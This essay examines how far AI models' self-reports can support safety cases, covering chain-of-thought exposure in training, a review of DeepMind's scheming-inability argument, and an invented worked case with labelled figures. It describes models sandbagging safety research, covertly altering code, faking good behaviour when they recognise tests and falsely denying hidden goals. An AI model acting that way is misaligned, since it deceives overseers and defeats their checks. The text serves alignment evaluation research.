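The 8% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect. Exposure has little effect if the reward code doesn't use the text, but a consistent penalty in a small share of episodes could teach a habit that spreads to other tasks. In some exposed episodes, the reward code included preference models, which score a whole response, so how the reasoning looked could have affected the score. The paraphrase test can't determine the size of the effect because it covered mathematics without tools, while much of the exposure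 happened in computer use and office work.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the error as a failure of process. The same fault went unnoticed throughout the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a separate fault had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training. The problem continued after Mythos Preview. According to a summary on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic later estimated that it affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

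A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the chain of thought visible to the reward code for only one of them. Researchers would then give both copies opportunities to cheat and count how often each one cheated and how often it mentioned the cheating in its chain of thought. If both cheated equally often but the copy trained with a visible chain of thought mentioned it less, the training would have made that copy's chain of thought weaker evidence. The tasks should include office and computer work as well as mathematics, and some should be long enough that the model needs to write down its plan.

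## How much evidence each use of a report requires

A developer can use the same answer from a model in several ways, some of which require much more evidence than others. An anonymous tip is enough for police to send an officer to look at a building, but they need more evidence to search it, and a court needs far more to convict its owner.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) applies the same rule to tests, so the more someone claims when interpreting or using a score, the more evidence they need. In *The argument-based approach to validity*, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) give a related reason to check each use separately: people may respond differently to the same measure in different contexts.

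### Three uses of a report

A self-report requires the least evidence when it is used only as a reason to investigate. If a model reports that it skipped some checks in a piece of code, an engineer can look at the code. Even if only one such report in ten leads to a real fault, the search may well be worth the time. The developer needs to know what the report means and roughly how often models without the fault produce the same one.

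A developer can also cite a report alongside independent evidence, such as behavioural tests, but the report then has to add something to that evidence. A denial adds nothing if the models that fool the tests are the same ones that give false denials.

A report requires the most evidence when a model's denial is the main support for the claim that it has no dangerous goal. The claim then depends on how often a model with such a goal would deny having it. Even if tests on 30 distinct planted behaviours produced no false denials, the true false-denial rate could still be nearly 10%, and those behaviours might not resemble the goal in question.

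| Use of the report | Tests it must pass | Error that matters most | Does current evidence reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to investigate | Wording, plus a rough rate of false admissions from models without the goal | False admissions, which waste investigators' time and can teach them to ignore true ones | Yes, when the admission contains details to check |
| Support beside independent evidence | Wording, observer comparison and known groups, with an intervention if the report has to hold in untested situations | False denials by the same models that the other evidence misses | Partly. Trained models report objectives in their instructions well, but report behaviours learned in training much less reliably |
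| Main support for the absence of a dangerous goal | All four tests, on the exact version in use, with goals that arose naturally | Any false denial | No |

### How outside reviewers test a safety case

Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also draws a conclusion from not finding something, though it doesn't cite self-reports. DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Gemini did poorly on the tests of both abilities that DeepMind cites.

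*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because developers tend to look for evidence that confirms their own case.

The reviewers started with the main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and its argument covered only harm from scheming. The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The damage required no stealth, and a model with access to a similar update system might not need stealth either.

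The reviewers also judged how strongly the tests supported a narrow and a broad version of each claim. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked robust high-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

A reviewer could also judge a denial this way, separating the narrow claim that the model will say "No" in the next interview from the broad claim that it has no hidden goal.

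Barrett and colleagues didn't publish likelihood ratios for the tests because they thought the numbers would be too subjective, and that the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results applied to deployment. These are good reasons to be wary of precise figures in a real safety case, but invented figures can still show how an argument works and where it would fail.

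The sandbagging objection applies even more directly to self-reports than to test results. A model that understood its situation would have the means and a motive to fail a test of that understanding, so treating failure as evidence of inability partly assumes the conclusion. A model's denial that it has a goal raises the same problem, and denying a goal takes much less skill than convincingly failing a long series of tasks.

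The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. That standard may be too harsh for an exploratory research paper. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for presenting its argument unusually clearly, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

### A worked case: holding back on safety research

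Suppose a developer uses a model for AI safety research and wants to cite the model's claim that it isn't holding back effort on this work. If the claim were false, the model could leave weaknesses in the safeguards for its successors.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study tested a limited set of scenarios, and there is also evidence of covert misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes.

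Holding back is also hard to detect. In its February risk report, Anthropic describes an automated audit that looked for ten odd behaviours researchers had given an older Claude model through its instructions. The audit found seven and missed three, including a passive form of sandbagging on research that looked much like ordinary lack of ability.

The developer claims, "When this version of the model works as a research agent inside the company, it does less than 10% worse on safety tasks than on equally hard tasks with another purpose." To check this, the developer gives the model the same coding problems twice, describing them once as part of an oversight tool and once as part of a shopping website. The results vary so much that this comparison reliably detects only a shortfall of 30% or more, and it finds none. The developer still thinks there is a 5% chance of a shortfall between 10%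 and 30%.

The developer therefore asks the model, "When a task is meant to make AI systems easier to oversee, do you put in less effort than on other tasks?" The model reports that it does not.

To measure how much evidence the denial provides, the developer trains 40 copies of the model to do worse on safety tasks, typically by about 40%. Half learn this from example transcripts, and the rest through reinforcement learning with a faulty scoring program that rewards cutting corners on safety tasks. The developer also trains 40 matched copies without the habit. All the results in the table are invented, and the last column shows the estimated chance of a shortfall if the developer relied on that row alone.

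| Test | Invented result | Estimate after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 30% of copies count openly refusing a task as "less effort"; after a rewrite, 97% understand the question as intended | 5% |
| Observer comparison | Copies' estimates of their own shortfall correlate at 0.50 with the measured shortfall; another model's estimates correlate at 0.15 | 5% |
| Known groups, all copies | 27 of 40 with the habit admit it, as do 2 of 40 without it | 1.8% |
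| Known groups, faulty scoring only | 8 of 20 with the habit admit it, as does 1 of 20 without it | 3.2% |
| Intervention | After the developer weakens the habit in those 20 copies to a 15% shortfall, 1 of 20 admits it | 5% |

The wording test matters here because some models openly refuse safety work. In the UK study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often declined research they described as inappropriate or concerning. An open refusal doesn't deceive anyone, so the question should exclude it.

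The first two tests leave the estimate at 5%. They show that the copies understand the question and that their reports contain some information an outsider lacks, but they don't measure the rate of false denials.

In the known-groups test, 13 of the 40 copies with the habit deny it, so the likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.325/0.95, or about 0.34. That lowers the estimate to 1.8%. But 19 of the 20 copies that learned the habit from transcripts admit it, and only 8 of the 20 that learned it from faulty scoring do. The developer doesn't know how a natural habit would have arisen, so it should use the worse result. The ratio is then 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and the estimate is 3.2%. Because that group has only 20 copies, its true admission rate could be as low as 19%, which would put the estimate at 4.3%.

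The intervention shows that even 3.2% is too optimistic. When the habit is weak enough to be in the range that worries the developer, copies with the habit say they have it no more often than copies without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the model's denial leaves the estimate at 5%. The model's answer is evidence only about large shortfalls, which the comparison of coding tasks would have caught anyway.

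*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, calls the step from test performance to real-world performance "extrapolation". That step fails here because the developer assumed that answers about a strong habit would be a good guide to answers about a weak one.

A real model could plausibly behave like this. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but he is less confident that the same is true of underperformance from a lack of motivation, which "clearly does exist somewhat". A model that stops checking its work slightly too early may never have made a decision it could report.

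The developer shouldn't cite the denial as evidence for its claim. Running more pairs of coding tasks would be better. Detecting a shortfall half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks, but the result wouldn't depend on what the model says about itself. The model could still behave differently if it recognised the comparison as a test.

### Tests that share a flaw

A developer will usually want to combine several pieces of evidence. Suppose it has an interview, a behavioural test and an automated audit, and each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same model only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

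Now suppose that 10% of dangerous models recognise any test and behave well in it. All three methods miss these models. To keep each method's overall miss rate at 20%, each must miss about 11% of the other dangerous models. The chance that every test misses is:

*P(all k tests miss) = s + (1 − s) × qᵏ*

Here *s* is the share of dangerous models that fool every test, and *q* is the chance that a single test misses one of the other dangerous models. In the table, the initial estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous is 5%, and harmless models are assumed to always pass.

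| Number of tests passed | Estimate if misses are independent | Estimate with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Less than 0.000001% | 0.5% |

A developer who wrongly assumed that three tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about thirteen. Seven more tests would barely change the true risk, but the developer would calculate that it was close to zero.

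DeepMind's safety case used 11 tests of situational awareness, but Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them followed one pattern, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They counted only about three truly distinct tests.

The flaw may also be more common among dangerous models than among models in general. Mowshowitz argues that awareness of being tested undermines an alignment assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A developer that measures test awareness in ordinary models could therefore choose too low a value for *s*.

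*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic initially hoped to avoid relying on any one kind of evidence by making three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't want to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None of these was strong enough, because models without monitoring could already do "quite scary things", the company couldn't rule out rare misalignment, and its monitoring was incomplete. The published report instead defended a few dozen smaller claims.

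That approach fits the evidence better, but shared flaws are harder to spot among dozens of claims than among three. For each pair of claims, a developer should ask what could make both false at once. An interview and a behavioural audit, for example, could both fail because the model recognises tests. An audit of the training data would be less affected by that problem, so it would complement an interview better than a second interview would.

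### When validation lapses

Error rates describe the version of the model that researchers tested. Barrett and colleagues point out that evidence about one version guarantees nothing about a slightly updated version unless the developer controls the changes and repeats the relevant tests. More broadly, Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries maintain safety cases from the start of development until a system goes out of use.

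Some changes would obviously affect self-reports. After pilot use of Claude Mythos Preview revealed reckless behaviour, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised privileges. Some of these tasks began after the misbehaviour had already happened and taught the model to admit what had gone wrong. This seems a sensible way to make a model more candid about its mistakes, but a rate of false denials measured before the training would no longer apply. The new rate of false denials about lasting goals could be higher, lower or unchanged.

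Validation can also lapse when a developer acts on the answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous goal. In an interview, 40 of the 50 admit it and 10 deny it, and the other 950 truthfully deny it. So about 1% of the models that deny having the goal are dangerous.

The developer retrains the 40 that admitted the goal. The training removes the goal in 20 of them and only the admission in the other 20. All 1,000 models now deny having the goal, but 30 of them still have it. There are fewer dangerous models than before, but the chance that a model is dangerous despite its denial has tripled to 3%.

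This can happen without any training on the interview questions. A developer might try several training methods and keep the one that produces the most reassuring answers.

In its April risk update, Anthropic describes a way to limit such effects. When its monitoring or audits reveal a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. The researchers don't train against the original monitoring and audits or use them to refine the fix, so these can still serve as a check afterwards. A developer could similarly set aside some interview questions that nobody uses while developing the model.

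This separation can't be perfect, because people still decide what to fix based on what the audits find. Mowshowitz worries that a developer who knows what it will measure is likely to end up managing the measurement, even without training on it directly.

A safety case should state what would make a self-report no longer valid. This might include any further training, a new set of tools, a large gain in ability, or the appearance of the interview questions in the training data. Gains in ability matter because, according to Barrett and colleagues, tests for stealth will stop working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat them. An interview that worked only because earlier models were bad at keeping secrets would fail in the same way.

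### Answers in a test and conduct in use

Even if a model hasn't changed, test results may not apply to ordinary use. In its February report, Anthropic calls this the "biggest challenge" in its alignment assessments.

Suppose a model holds back on safety research in real work, behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and denies holding back. A developer who compares the denial with the model's behaviour in tests will find that they match and record the false denial as accurate. Each time the developer repeats the comparison, the model will seem more reliable.

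The UK's AI Security Institute showed the four models records of real coding work and records from its own evaluation software, and asked which were which. Their accuracy was close to chance. This is some evidence that a well-built test can be hard to tell from ordinary work, at least for those models. It is weaker evidence about interviews on hidden goals or about newer models. The models' answers were also a kind of report, so a model could in principle have recognised a test without saying so.

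To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic gives the model the same instructions and tools that staff use, bases scenarios on real internal work, and rejects simulated messages that look artificial. For most of the tests that its argument depends on, Anthropic also compares results with and without changes to the model's activations meant to suppress the model's belief that it is being tested.

A developer could also interview a model with and without suppressing its belief that it is being tested. If copies with a known goal admitted it 80% of the time without the suppression but only 30% with it, the developer could not safely use the 80% figure for a model that thought it was at work. Altering the activations could also affect the answers directly, so the developer would need the same sham and placebo controls as in other intervention studies.

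A developer could also require the model to list the checks it skipped at the end of each real task, and engineers could compare a random sample of these lists with the full record. This would test small, specific reports rather than a general denial, but in work where the answers matter. Real use can also reveal problems that tests miss. The most worrying early behaviour of Mythos Preview was discovered during complex internal work, not in Anthropic's evaluation suite.

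### Whether to admit self-reports at all

Some researchers would keep claims about a model's intentions, and therefore its reports about them, out of the main argument. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) considered the science of alignment too immature for alignment to be a core safety argument. They preferred to argue that a model is unable to scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm if it did, or that safeguards would stop it. The last two arguments can succeed even if the model is lying about its goals.

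This position has a strong logical basis. A denial is meant to show that the model isn't deceptive, but a deceptive model could choose to give the same denial. Delaney and colleagues don't include self-reports among the key evidence they recommend on a model's motives. They list tests that tempt the model to misbehave, incidents in which it exploited its scoring, studies of its internals, and records of misbehaviour.

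*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues that training a model to deny its own states and preferences could make its other self-reports less truthful. It cites earlier work in which narrow training in dishonesty spread to other topics. The argument depends on the trained denials being false, which nobody has established for consciousness. The paper also predicts, but does not show, that the effect would spread to reports about goals. A developer could test that prediction by comparing admission rates in copies of a model with and without the training.

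Other researchers think self-reports are so easy to collect that it would be foolish to ignore them. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could ask trained models general questions about safety and compliance at scale, without knowing in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for. An open question can reveal a goal that nobody thought to test for, whereas a behavioural test has to create a situation in which the goal affects what the model does.

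Anthropic has already used models' confessions in a safety argument, though indirectly. According to its February report, models trained to lie about certain facts readily admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers needed intensive training to stop a model from confessing its hidden objective. Anthropic takes these results as some evidence that small changes to its normal training wouldn't produce a subtly misaligned model. This argument rests on how hard it is to train a model to lie well, so it doesn't require believing the current model's denial. But the models in those studies were weaker than Opus 4.6, and a model that acquired a goal by accident might not confess as readily.

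Persistent questioning may also overcome a model's reluctance. When Anthropic gave recent models a secret password and had another AI system try to extract it over long conversations, none of the models could keep it reliably. As in SHADE-Arena, however, the secret was in the models' instructions, which may have made it harder to keep.

Supporters of using self-reports can also point out that a deceptive model has some control over behavioural tests, since it can behave well in them or fail on purpose. If that were enough to exclude evidence, a safety case would have to exclude most behavioural evidence too. But a model has more control over its self-reports. It can fake a denial just by saying "No", whereas to fake a consistent level of ability across hundreds of varied tasks, it has to know how well it ought to do on each one.

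The case for counting a model's admissions as evidence is much stronger than the case for counting its denials, because an admission can lead investigators to evidence that the model doesn't control. The value of a denial depends entirely on error rates that researchers have measured in other models.

A developer whose safety argument doesn't rely on denials can still interview every model, investigate the admissions, and publish the questions and all the answers, so that reviewers can see whether it has quoted only the reassuring ones. If a denial has passed the relevant tests, the developer can cite it as minor support. A reviewer can check that the support is minor by deleting every denial from the safety case and seeing whether the argument still holds.
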